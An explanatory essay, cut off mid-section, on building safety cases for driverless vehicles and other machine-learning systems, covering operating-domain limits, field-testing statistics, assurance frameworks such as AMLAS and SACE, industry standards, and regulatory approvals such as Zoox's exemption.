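# Safety Cases for Machine-Learning Systems: Restricted Operating Conditions, Field Testing and Their Limits

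## What a safety case is and why machine learning strains it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in the nuclear, defence and medical industries have long written safety cases for equipment whose failure could kill people. Makers of driverless vehicles now write them too, partly because international regulation requires a safety argument before an automated vehicle can obtain type approval, the official clearance for a vehicle model (*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, 2025).

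The definition includes the use and the setting because the same machine can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that helps residents of a retirement home. A physically identical robot in a factory would face different hazards and need different protections. The definition also says "acceptably" safe. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so a safety case has to show that the remaining risk is low enough, not that no risk remains.

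Safety cases become harder to write when the system has a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. The standard example is the software that picks out pedestrians in a driverless car's camera images. As a simple fallback, developers often restrict where and when such a system runs, operate it under those conditions for a long time, and point to how rarely it has failed.

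### Claims, arguments and evidence

A common framework for safety cases is Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) applies to driverless vehicles. A claim is a statement about a property of the system. Evidence is the factual material that supports the claim, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption.

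A driverless shuttle on a fixed route shows how the parts fit together. *A Pragmatic Approach to Safe Operation for Driverless Shuttles During Development*, by Strauß, Pinke and colleagues, describes how the car-parts maker Continental prepared such a prototype. The team confined its analysis to the intended route, divided the route into segments, and listed the road layout, the signs, and the people and vehicles the shuttle might meet in each one. It then looked for hazards and found that on some stretches parked cars could block the view of both the sensors and the safety operator, a person aboard who can stop the vehicle, so a pedestrian crossing the road might come into sight very late. The team lowered the shuttle's speed on those stretches and told the operator to take special care.

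To turn this into a safety case, an engineer would start from the claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe on its route. That claim is too vague to test, so the engineer splits it by segment and hazard into precise claims, such as "Beside the parked cars, the shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out four metres ahead." A calculation can provide part of the evidence for this claim. A vehicle at speed *v* that takes time *t* to react and then brakes with deceleration *a* travels *vt* + *v*²/2*a* before it stops. Suppose the reaction time is half a second and the deceleration is 3 metres per second squared. The shuttle then needs 7.9 metres to stop from 20 km/h, so it hits the pedestrian, but only 2.7 metres from 10 km/h, so it stops in time.

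| Part | In the shuttle's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | Beside the parked cars, the shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out four metres ahead. |
| Argument | At 10 km/h the stopping distance is 2.7 metres, which is less than four. |
| Evidence | Brake tests on wet and dry road; logs of the delay between a pedestrian's appearance and the braking command. |
| Assumption | Nobody steps out closer than four metres. |

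A sceptical reader should question the assumption. People do step out closer than that, and the author must either justify the figure or accept the risk openly. Safety engineers call a stated reason to doubt a step in the argument a defeater. Strauß and colleagues give a good one for the claim that the safety operator will catch whatever the software gets wrong. A standing operator may be unable to reach the emergency button if the vehicle jolts hard, and an operator who has watched the shuttle behave well for weeks may have stopped paying close attention. Strauß and colleagues conclude that for some failures the vehicle has to bring itself to a safe state. In their prototype, the brake system triggers an emergency stop if the main control unit fails.

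### What a learned component takes away

Conventional safety engineering handles functions like that emergency stop well. An engineer can write the requirement in one sentence: if the control unit fails, apply the brakes. A colleague can check the design and the code against that sentence, and a tester can switch off the control unit and see whether the brakes engage. For small critical programs, mathematicians can sometimes prove that the code meets the requirement for every possible input. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) lists the typical products of this work as safety analyses, software inspections and functional tests. All of them depend on a written description of what the software should do.

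A safety case is easier to write for a system that operates in a controlled setting. London's Docklands Light Railway, for example, has long run trains without drivers. Physical barriers limit people's access to the tracks and a signalling system controls train movements, so the railway's designers could describe fairly completely what the trains would face. McDermid and colleagues credit driverless systems of this type with good safety records and contrast them with vehicles on open roads, where the surroundings change constantly and the vehicle observes only part of them.

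Most of the half-second in the shuttle's calculation depends on the pedestrian detector. If the detector needs half a second longer than expected, the stopping distance from 10 km/h grows to 4.1 metres and the claim in the table is false. To verify the detector in the conventional way, an engineer would need a specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, covering a child in a raincoat, a man bent over a pram and a woman half behind a van. Nobody knows how to write that in terms of pixels, so developers train a network on examples, and the examples stand in for the specification. As McDermid and colleagues put it, with machine learning "the objectives are not directly defined."

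Conventional methods of checking software work less well on neural networks. An inspector who reads a network's code learns how it multiplies numbers, but its behaviour depends on millions of trained values that have no individual meaning to check. A tester can show the network many images, but a correct answer on one does not guarantee a correct answer on another that looks nearly the same to a person.

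Much of the research that Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed in 2019 concerned pointwise robustness. A classifier *f* is robust at an image *x* if *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every image *y* within some small neighbourhood of *x*, so slight changes to the picture never change the answer. A computer can sometimes prove this formally, but the proof adds little to a safety case. The choice of neighbourhood was arbitrary, and the usual mathematical distance between images matches poorly with what people see as similar. No one can list in advance all the images around which the property ought to hold. An attacker also isn't limited to slight changes and can cover a stop sign. Other techniques prove broader properties, but they need a specification as input, and perception lacks one.

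In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a longer report on the same project, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) judged the verification techniques of the time too immature to support claims about how learned components behave. Conventional analysis was still useful for the code around the network. When the 2019 team ran such an analysis on YOLO, a popular open-source vision program, they found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero and unchecked operations that could load wrong but plausible values into the network. These faults are worth fixing, but a network loaded with the correct values can still fail to detect a pedestrian.

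Developers can offer other evidence. In the method that McDermid and colleagues set out, developers show that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then test the trained model on realistic but difficult data that played no part in its development. These tests measure performance on a particular collection of images, and how far that performance carries over to the street depends on how well the images resemble what the vehicle will encounter there. The method's designers concede that they do not specify precisely how much evidence is enough. Given these limits, developers would understandably rather measure the vehicle's performance on the road.

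### Operating limits and road experience

Counting means little until someone has specified where the vehicle drives. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. An ODD for the shuttle might allow marked roads in daylight at up to 20 km/h, with no snow. Many places could fit that description. The target operational domain is the set of conditions the shuttle meets where it actually runs, including how often each occurs, such as two hundred children leaving a school at the same time every afternoon. The *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, therefore ties some parts of the safety case to the real location.

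Field testing means collecting evidence by operating the real system in its real setting over time. Zurich Airport, for example, announced a shuttle from the Chinese company WeRide to carry staff on a dedicated route between an employee entrance and a maintenance area. A safety driver would ride along at first, according to TechNode's *Europe's first self-driving bus shuttle service for airport launches in Switzerland* (2025). The project began in March 2025, and the first trips without a safety driver followed in September 2026, after tests covering more than 15,000 kilometres, according to Corriere del Ticino's *All'aeroporto di Zurigo i bus navetta viaggiano senza autista* (2026). The airport ran the first of these trips empty and expected to admit employees after about four weeks, according to Borrás's *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle* (2026). Staff in a remote cockpit now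 monitor the two vehicles, according to Zurich Airport's *Automated shuttle buses now operate without a safety driver on board*.

The usual summary of a field test is a failure rate, which is how often a defined bad event occurs per mile, trip or scenario. The rate depends heavily on how that event is defined. Metro Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026) reports that NAVI, a public shuttle service in Jacksonville, Florida, covered more than 61,000 miles in autonomous mode in its first year without "a safety incident caused by the autonomous driving system". A crash caused by another driver would not count under that definition, though it could injure the passengers just as badly. A count of zero also doesn't mean the underlying rate is zero, because a service that averaged one such incident every 100,000 miles would more often than not complete 61,000 miles without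 any.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, operating limits and road experience yield an argument that developers make in many forms:

1. The system runs only under conditions D.
2. It has run under D for a long time with few failures.
3. The future system and its future conditions will resemble those already tested.
4. So it will be acceptably safe.

Each step needs its own support, and good evidence for one may do nothing for the next.

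A fixed route limits where the shuttle goes, but the route can still have fog or roadworks. Either the vehicle or a person watching it has to notice that conditions are outside D and respond safely. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay inside its intended domain, and ask for separate evidence about how it behaves outside that domain.

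The driving record needs an accurate count of distance, a definition of failure that nobody changes afterwards, and reporting that catches the failures that occur. It must also specify whether a safety driver was aboard, because kilometres driven with one are evidence about the software and the driver together. If the driver sometimes intervened, the software might have had several collisions on its own even though the log shows none, and only a careful analysis of the interventions can identify them.

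Removing the driver therefore also makes it harder to claim that real use will resemble the trials, because the system that carries passengers next month differs from the one that built up the record. Retraining the pedestrian detector has the same effect, since it can change the detector's response to images it used to handle correctly. The surroundings change too, as when a new building goes up beside the route or a cycle lane opens. In the 2020 report, Bloomfield and colleagues list extrapolating from trials to real use among the significant new difficulties in assuring autonomous vehicles. They want every safety case to address whether a system that was trustworthy at launch will remain so as its environment and the threats to it change.

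Even if the first three steps are secure, the conclusion follows only if someone has decided what failure rate is acceptable and the record is long enough to provide evidence about events that rare. A shuttle could run for a year beside those parked cars without a child darting out between them, and its perfect record would contain no information about the hazard that worried the engineers.

In 2019, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that using trials and experience to support claims of safety in deployment, a strategy they called "drive to safety", "is unlikely to be successful by itself". They cited two papers from 2016, one of them a study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation of how many miles such a demonstration would take. They added that security threats make matters worse. This seems right, and more mileage would not solve the problem, because a deliberate attacker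 looks for the situation that the vehicle handles badly. Ten million miles without incident before any attack therefore provide very little evidence of how the vehicle would handle one.

If nobody can specify or verify perception, observing the whole vehicle on the road is arguably the most direct evidence available, and a safety case should not discount it in favour of documentation. Bloomfield and colleagues list prior experience and statistical testing as legitimate evidence, alongside the design and formal analysis. Most standards for these vehicles also call for some form of safety case, which can combine these sources. But a modest driving record persuades mainly those who already had good grounds to expect a safe vehicle, and the methods that used to supply those grounds are weaker for a learned component.

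## How developers build the argument from operating limits and road experience

A developer has to decide whether to launch a driverless vehicle before it has driven enough to show whether it is safe. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) provides a template for the argument behind that decision. Wagner and Carlan wrote it at Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh firm that works with makers of driverless cars and trucks. The template publishes the top nine levels of the argument, but it contains no test results because it doesn't describe a particular vehicle.

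### From the top claim to the evidence

The template begins with the claim that the "autonomous driver", meaning the system that perceives the road and controls the vehicle, is safe enough to operate in its ODD. A developer who adopts this wording makes no claim about safety on roads or in weather outside the ODD.

Wagner and Carlan support the top claim with claims about the developer's organisation, its engineering and the vehicle's operation. The developer has to show that it manages safety responsibly, that its engineers designed and tested the vehicle against the hazards they identified, and that it deals properly with hazards that emerge in service.

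Most of the numbers are in the engineering branch. For each hazard, engineers draw a quantitative fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of conditions that lead to the hazard, with an expected frequency for each condition. Suppose the hazard is a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The engineers expect this once every 1,000 miles, a late response from the detector in one such encounter in 10,000, and a collision in one late response in ten. Multiplying the three figures gives one collision per 100 million miles.

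If the estimated collision rate is too high, the easiest remedy may be to change the route. Wagner and Carlan give the example of routes that avoid school zones, bike lanes and densely populated areas. If a route with fewer parked cars cut the encounters to one every 10,000 miles, the estimate would fall to one collision per billion miles without any improvement in the detector.

Road experience also supplies figures for this calculation, but it supports some much better than others. A million test miles on the original route would produce about a thousand encounters, enough to check how often pedestrians step out, but on average only a tenth of one late detection. The figure for the detector would therefore still depend almost entirely on simulation and recorded images. Multiplying the figures can also underestimate the risk if engineers measure each effect separately in good weather, because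 rain at dusk may delay the detector and lengthen the braking distance at the same time.

Wagner and Carlan attach safety performance indicators, measurements that can reveal that a claim is false, to the claims in a safety case. Some indicators, such as crashes, traffic violations and near hits, measure harm or near-harm directly but become informative only as the fleet drives more. Others, such as sensor malfunctions and missed detections, may predict harm and are available earlier, in simulation and road tests. If an indicator crosses its threshold in service, the developer has to find out why and may have to ground the fleet in the meantime.

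At launch, every indicator must be within its threshold, but Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that the data are then too few to give much confidence that the indicators are truly within them. They justify launching by what they call a positive trust balance. The developer cannot prove that the risk is low, so it supports that expectation with testing, rigorous engineering, a commitment to monitor the fleet and a sound safety culture. I doubt anyone has a better option, but it means that passengers and pedestrians bear some risk while the developer collects the evidence.

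They do not allow a developer to set a low standard for launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs.

Aurora, a developer of driverless vehicles, has published the first four levels of its own argument. It acquired the framework with Uber's self-driving unit, which Wagner and Carlan identify as the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars. Aurora's argument has five main claims:

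- The vehicle drives proficiently in normal operation.
- It is fail-safe.
- It is resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company continuously evaluates and improves the vehicle and its safety processes.
- The company is trustworthy.

This division makes it easier to see which claims a driving record supports. A log of ordinary miles is good evidence about normal driving but not about a computer failure at motorway speed. The Open Autonomy template puts both topics in its engineering branch, where a reader could more easily mistake the miles for evidence about failures.

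Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, takes the absence of unreasonable risk as its top-level goal. It sorts hazards by whether they arise from the vehicle's architecture, driving behaviour or operation, and sets criteria for the remaining risk. It estimates that risk from real and simulated driving before launch, then checks the estimate against experience after launch. It also has a separate procedure for judging how credible the evidence and the argument are.

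Wagner and Carlan consider all three frameworks compatible. They have an interest in saying so, since their firm offers a template meant to suit every developer and reviewed Uber's framework before publication. The frameworks do resemble one another, but claims this general are easy to agree on. The Open Autonomy template, for example, leaves each developer to choose how many crashes are too many.

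### How a stop-sign detector inherits the limits

None of these top-level claims explains how a restriction on the vehicle applies to a neural network inside it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, applying a method called AMLAS to a hypothetical stop-sign detector.

Developers start by deciding how many missed stop signs are tolerable for the vehicle over a given distance, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then work out how many signs the vehicle will meet. Suppose they tolerate one miss in 10,000 miles. On a country route with a sign every two miles, the vehicle may miss one sign in 5,000. In a town with five signs per mile, it may miss only one in 50,000. A detector that is good enough for the country route could therefore be ten times too unreliable for the town.

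The later steps depend on the operating conditions in other ways.

| Step | Stop-sign example | What it assumes about operation |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | A tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles | How many signs the route has |
| Detector | Correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres of the sign | Top speed and worst-case braking |
| Trained model | A score of at least 0.90 across listed conditions | The range of rain, fog, light, obstruction and damage to signs |
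| Data | Images of British signs in each viable combination of conditions | The country, the camera and the weather |
| Verification | The score stays above 0.90 up to a stated level of fog | The heaviest fog in normal operation |
| Deployment | Repeated tests on the vehicle's own computer, then monitoring | The hardware, the software and the images the camera will deliver |

The score in the table is mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and position errors into a number between 0 and 1. Paterson and colleagues list four levels of rain, four of fog, four settings for glare, and three each for ambient light, obstruction and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, before engineers remove the impossible ones. The list omits snow, so engineers who followed it would have no reason to collect or test snowy images, and the safety case would not support using the detector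 in snow.

The data rarely match the requirement exactly. In the worked example, the vehicle will drive in Britain, but the images come from Germany and from a different camera. The engineers remove the signs that Britain does not use and argue that the two cameras perform comparably. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain because they find too few real ones. These fixes are sensible, but each adds an assumption that the engineers have to defend, and a reason to doubt any of these assumptions would weaken every later step of the argument.

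Limits found during verification can change the operating conditions set earlier. Testers add fog to the images until the score drops below 0.90, which in the example happens at 0.5 on an artificial scale. If normal operation brings less fog than that, the engineers can argue that the detector is robust enough. Otherwise they need a better detector or a stricter weather limit. Someone also has to convert 0.5 into metres of visibility on a real road, because the vehicle needs a measurable limit at which to stop driving.

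A reader of such a safety case could easily mistake a score of 0.90 for a failure rate. The score is an average, so the detector could still miss every sign in front of a red-brick wall. The score is also a poor guide to failures per mile, because the test images deliberately over-represent difficult conditions. To estimate failures per mile, engineers need road data on how often each condition occurs. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question.

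Experience in use can reveal hazards as well as add to a count of successes or failures. One team applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer and is now in clinical trials and clinical use. The team discovered that the system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team reopened its original hazard analysis because nobody had identified this hazard during design. A single case was enough to show that the list of hazards was incomplete, which a long record of correct classifications would have obscured.

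### Arguing for the limits themselves

AMLAS starts from a description of the operating environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) requires developers to justify that description. SACE's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It has two parts, one about operation inside the stated conditions and one about what happens outside them. The Open Autonomy template's top claim is narrower, covering only operation inside the stated conditions.

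SACE begins with the operating context. The developer states what the system does without human help, defines its operating conditions, and lists the scenarios it may meet in them. Reviewers then check the definition and the list, partly by comparing the list with data from systems already in operation. Even a small amount of road experience is very useful for this check. If a shuttle meets a horse and the list contains no animals, the list is incomplete, even if the shuttle drove past smoothly. The definition of the operating conditions can also be too coarse.

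The later stages build on this context. Hawkins and colleagues describe a hazardous scenario as a combination of an operating scenario, a state of the environment and a decision by the system. Developers write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the system must behave to keep those scenarios from causing harm, and divide it into requirements for the subsystems. AMLAS then covers any component that uses machine learning.

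For the claim about leaving the stated conditions, Hawkins and colleagues show how a vehicle might detect a limit, using the example of a car that may drive only in rain below a certain intensity. The car has no instrument that measures rainfall precisely, so it relies on the sensor for its automatic wipers and treats the rapid setting as the limit. This works because the wipers reach that setting before the rain becomes too heavy for the car to handle safely. The resulting safety margin reduces the time the car can spend driving.

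Handing control to a person at the car's operating limit takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. At 60 mph, the car travels more than 900 metres in that time. A developer who relies on handover therefore needs evidence that the car can stay safe for at least that long after detecting the problem.

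In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", and they cover only the work done before deployment. A developer could therefore follow the guidance carefully and still lack two things that the argument from road experience depends on: a target to compare the driving record with, and a plan for keeping the safety case accurate after launch.

### Industry standards and "proven in use"

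UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and includes questions about what developers may have overlooked. According to Wagner and Carlan, developers working to UL 4600 use field data mainly to test the assumptions in the safety case, and they must analyse how each change to the system affects the argument.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when no component has failed, such as when a working camera doesn't detect a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers search for the "triggering conditions" that expose such weaknesses and set a criterion for acceptable risk, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. Road tests help with both. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the verification of learned components, and AMLAS informed its development.

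The British specification PAS 1881 concerns trials of automated vehicles. Zenzic, a British organisation, published a framework to help developers follow it and related standards. Under that framework, evidence of safe operation has to cover the particular route, the safety driver, the passengers and other road users, so a good record from another town would not be enough.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems, allows a manufacturer to rely on a component's service history in place of some of the usual development evidence. This "proven in use" argument is the closest these standards come to an argument from experience alone. The component must be the same or nearly the same as the one in service, and its future use must be similar. For the strictest safety level, the manufacturer must show fewer than one observable incident per billion hours. If there have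 been no incidents, showing this at the 70 per cent confidence the standard accepts takes about 1.2 billion hours of service.

A part fitted to two million ordinary cars, each driven for an hour a day, would accumulate those hours in under two years, while a fleet of 5,000 driverless taxis running day and night would need about 27 years. The pedestrian detector would also have to remain essentially unchanged throughout, which no developer would want. A "proven in use" argument suits a mass-produced brake controller much better than a neural network that engineers retrain every few months.

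### What the law requires

Legal regimes differ in whether they require a safety case. International type-approval rules call for a safety argument, as the previous section noted. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 sets explicit performance requirements for fully automated vehicles and, as Wagner and Carlan point out, includes guidance for manufacturers on deriving test scenarios from the ODD. The operating limits therefore help determine which tests the vehicle must pass.

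In Britain, developers prepare safety cases for trials, using PAS 1881 as a guide to their content. For wider use, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the aim that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Developers can use this standard as a benchmark in a safety case, but "careful and competent" still has to be expressed as a number.

US federal law has no performance standards for automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is only now developing them. In July 2026 it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. It is also updating its technical guidance for developers for the first time since 2017. The measures it announced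 do not require developers to produce a safety case.

States add their own requirements. According to InsideEVs' reporting on the robotaxi company Zoox, a company that wants to charge for driverless rides in California needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission. A vehicle with federal clearance may therefore still not be allowed to carry paying passengers in San Francisco.

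### Approval by restriction

When regulators cannot measure a system's safety directly, they can limit where it runs and how many people it might harm. Such limits are also common for systems other than cars. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, conclude that most deployed autonomous systems operate under significant constraints on their surroundings, the people they interact with, or both. For instance, a robot that maintains a solar farm works behind a fence and has little contact with people.

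That conclusion reflects the judgement of about 30 participants who discussed case studies at a workshop in 2024. They did not count deployed systems, and several of their cases were prototypes or simulations. DAISY, a hospital triage assistant, for example, drew on real clinicians but had not yet been evaluated with real patients. The conclusion is still plausible. Farrell and colleagues regard the constraints as often a deliberate choice that makes deployment feasible and safe, rather than a defect. The difficulty comes when someone takes reliability within those constraints as evidence of reliability outside them.

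Zoox, which Amazon owns, shows how a regulator can make approval depend on restrictions. Its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals and cannot meet some federal rules written for human drivers. According to NHTSA, the company had operated its vehicles on public roads since August 2025 under an earlier exemption with its own conditions. It needed another exemption for commercial service, and NHTSA (2025) gave notice of Zoox's application that September. The following March, NHTSA (2026) invited public comment on the application and on what conditions to attach.

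The agency granted the exemption in July 2026. It covers parts of eight standards, on matters such as windscreen wipers, mirrors, brakes and crash protection, and runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, according to NHTSA (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) lists further conditions:

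- Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public.
- It must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road.
- It must publish maps of the areas where the vehicles operate.
- Its remote operators must be in the United States.

NHTSA can change the conditions in response to how the vehicles behave, and can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

The legal basis for the grant concerns the vehicle more than its driving. NHTSA accepted that the robotaxi is at least as safe overall as a vehicle that meets all the standards. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately", Claims Journal reported. The grant's conditions address that concern. Under one of them, NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it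 may expand as the technology matures.

The fleet cap offers limited reassurance. Its limits of 2,500 vehicles a year and two years are the maximums the exemption statute allows for this kind of application, and were not calculated from Zoox's record. Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time, and the cap would let it deploy almost fifty times as many. The cap also limits only the total harm and does not make any single trip safer.

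A published map also cannot exclude every dangerous condition, because some, such as smoke, can drift across any street on it. Shortly before the approval, Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly in active emergencies.

### What developers leave unpublished

The public can read the outlines of these arguments but seldom the supporting evidence. Wagner and Carlan published nine levels of their template because they believe safety should not be a competitive advantage, but they do not plan to publish their templates for the engineering documents that would support it. Aurora's public version has four levels and stops at more general claims. According to NHTSA, the public record of Zoox's application includes a file titled "PUBLIC_Confidential Appendices", which suggests that the company withheld some of its supporting material.

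Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since detailed test results could help competitors and a list of known weaknesses could help an attacker. But secrecy can also hide a weak safety case. A company can publish an excellent framework without showing that its vehicle meets any of the claims in it, and it has little incentive to publish a defeater that it could not answer. Wagner and Carlan invite readers to send them defeaters for their template, but readers see only the upper levels of the argument, so they can challenge its reasoning but not the test results.

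Regulators may see more, but Wagner and Carlan, whose firm has worked closely with the industry, write that regulators "often receive incomplete and optimistic views of risk". To judge whether the operating limits and road experience support a launch, an outside assessor would want to see the thresholds the developer set before testing, the interventions by safety drivers, and the software versions that failed their release tests. The failed versions would be especially informative, because a release process that has never rejected a version may be too easy to pass.

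## Defining the operating conditions and what the definition leaves out

The argument from operating limits begins with the claim that a system runs only under stated conditions. To support it, a developer has to list the conditions, give the vehicle a way to recognise when they no longer hold, and make sure it then stops or reaches safety. A developer can do one of these well and another badly. For example, a careful list may forbid driving in thick fog, but the vehicle can't reliably apply that limit if it can't tell thick fog from thin.

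### Writing the domain as a list

An ODD is usually a list of attributes with a range of allowed values for each. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) expresses an operating domain as a set of tuples, each with one value per attribute. For a shuttle, one tuple might be (marked road, daylight, light rain, 15 km/h). Engineers have to decide which attributes matter, which depends on how much detail they want. Some standards might include the type of asphalt because it affects how a vehicle handles.

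Lists of operating conditions can get long. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) extends part of an international standard to produce 232 entries for road vehicles, including 96 kinds of scenery, 55 road markings, 27 signs and 12 weather conditions. It leaves pedestrians and other vehicles to specialised detectors. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) keeps a domain manageable by dividing it into smaller parts, each of which describes a particular driving situation. It also labels each attribute to show, for example, whether the attribute can vary and whether it affects the learned component.

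Even a short list of attributes produces many combinations. The table below uses attributes from *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), whose main example is obstacle detection for driverless trains.

| Attribute | Values | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | none, rain, heavy rain, snow | 4 |
| Visibility | clear, dusty, very dusty, foggy | 16 |
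| Wind | calm, weak, moderate, strong | 64 |
| Temperature | very cold, cold, chilly, warm, hot | 320 |
| Season | spring, summer, autumn, winter | 1,280 |
| Railway line | urban, regional, freight, high-speed | 5,120 |

Snow does not fall in warm or hot weather, which rules out 512 of these combinations and leaves 4,608. The shape of the track adds far more combinations. Wiesbrock builds each stretch of track from three to seven sections that differ in length, curvature and direction. Four lengths, four curvatures and two directions give 32 kinds of section, and therefore more than 33 million possible tracks of five sections.

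Nobody can test every combination, so testers often cover every pair of values instead. For the six attributes in the table, 25 well-chosen tests are enough if we ignore the rule about snow. A fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as heavy rain, strong wind and a freight line, could still go undetected. Each test contains 20 combinations of three values, so 25 tests cover at most 500 of the 1,440 possible combinations.

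This kind of testing finds faults. *ComOpT* (2021) applied it in simulation to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and found situations in which the vehicle hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) uses an image generator to produce pictures of rare combinations, so testers can look for errors in conditions they have seldom photographed.

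### Conditions missing from the list

All of these methods start from attributes that someone has already written down. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) listed factors to consider when validating a driverless car and warned that any such list is unlikely to be complete. They argued that "geo-fencing", which restricts a vehicle to a mapped area, leaves most of the problem unsolved.

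Guidance such as the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* can prompt engineers to include things they might forget. It covers local traffic laws and social norms, means of communication, and how current the data on roads and other infrastructure are. It also covers rare events that the vehicle must still handle, such as a police traffic stop.

A longer list of attributes is harder to test, however, because adding one with four values quadruples the number of combinations in the table. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to leave out attributes that probably don't matter, and they will sometimes leave out one that does. A review by people who know the route can reduce this risk, but it can't show that the list is complete.

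### Recognising the boundary and stopping there

Some limits hold regardless of the system's output. The barriers along the Docklands Light Railway, for example, keep pedestrians off the line even if no computer detects them. A road vehicle has fewer such limits.

| Limit | How the system recognises it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| No people on the railway | It doesn't need to while the barrier holds | A fence |
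| Only approved streets | It compares its position with a map | Software that refuses other routes |
| A maximum speed | It measures its speed | A speed limiter |
| No thick fog | It estimates visibility from its sensors | Software that orders a stop once the fog has arrived |

The fog limit is the weakest of these because fog can impair the sensors the vehicle needs to detect it. Physical enforcement is also incomplete because a fence keeps out people but not ice. But it removes a whole class of situations that the software would otherwise have to handle, and engineers can inspect a fence much more easily than a neural network.

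Ünal and colleagues tested how well general-purpose AI models could recognise the 232 entries in their list from photographs. They chose ten photographs that showed each entry clearly, mostly in daylight. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the right entry in 40 per cent of the images when given a plain list of possible labels. The team then split the task among five specialised prompts and asked for step-by-step reasoning, which raised the figure to 73 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with the same prompts.

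The team judged this too low for an onboard sensor that decides whether a vehicle may drive itself, but good enough to help people check routes in advance. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But a clear daylight photograph is an easier test than the view through a dirty lens at dusk.

False alarms also matter. On a second set of images, which contained more common objects, Gemini found 98 per cent of the labelled items, but 29 per cent of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92 per cent, and 18 per cent of its reports were wrong. Ünal and colleagues note that a vehicle that stops unnecessarily in dense traffic creates a hazard, so the more sensitive detector is not always safer.

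The vehicle also has to recognise the boundary early enough to act. It can refuse to start a journey in fog, but if fog descends halfway along a motorway, it has to drive through some of it to find a safe place to stop. McDermid and colleagues add that handing control to a person may be impracticable or unethical at that point, so the vehicle may have to cope with the fog on its own.

### When the model's limits differ from the written ones

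A vehicle can also stay within every written limit and still meet a scene that its software handles badly. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid) argues that this is likely with learned components because people write the ODD in human terms, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers.

Ryan and McDermid start with conventional equipment. Engineers can build a pump to work within a temperature range, and a thermometer shows when the pump has left it. A human operator also understands the surroundings much as the designers do, and can step in when something looks wrong. Ryan and McDermid say that neither safeguard is available for an autonomous system with a learned component. They show a picture of street art on a building that the vision program YOLO classified as a bus. A typical operational design domain (ODD) would not exclude that street. An engineer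 could add "no murals" to the ODD, but that would not cover an advertisement on the side of a van.

Shahbeigi and colleagues analysed a lane-keeping system that tests this argument in more detail. The car travels along a US highway at 31 metres per second, and a neural network finds the lane markings. In the conventional style, the system's requirement would begin "When lane markings are visible", which an engineer would naturally take to mean visible to a driver.

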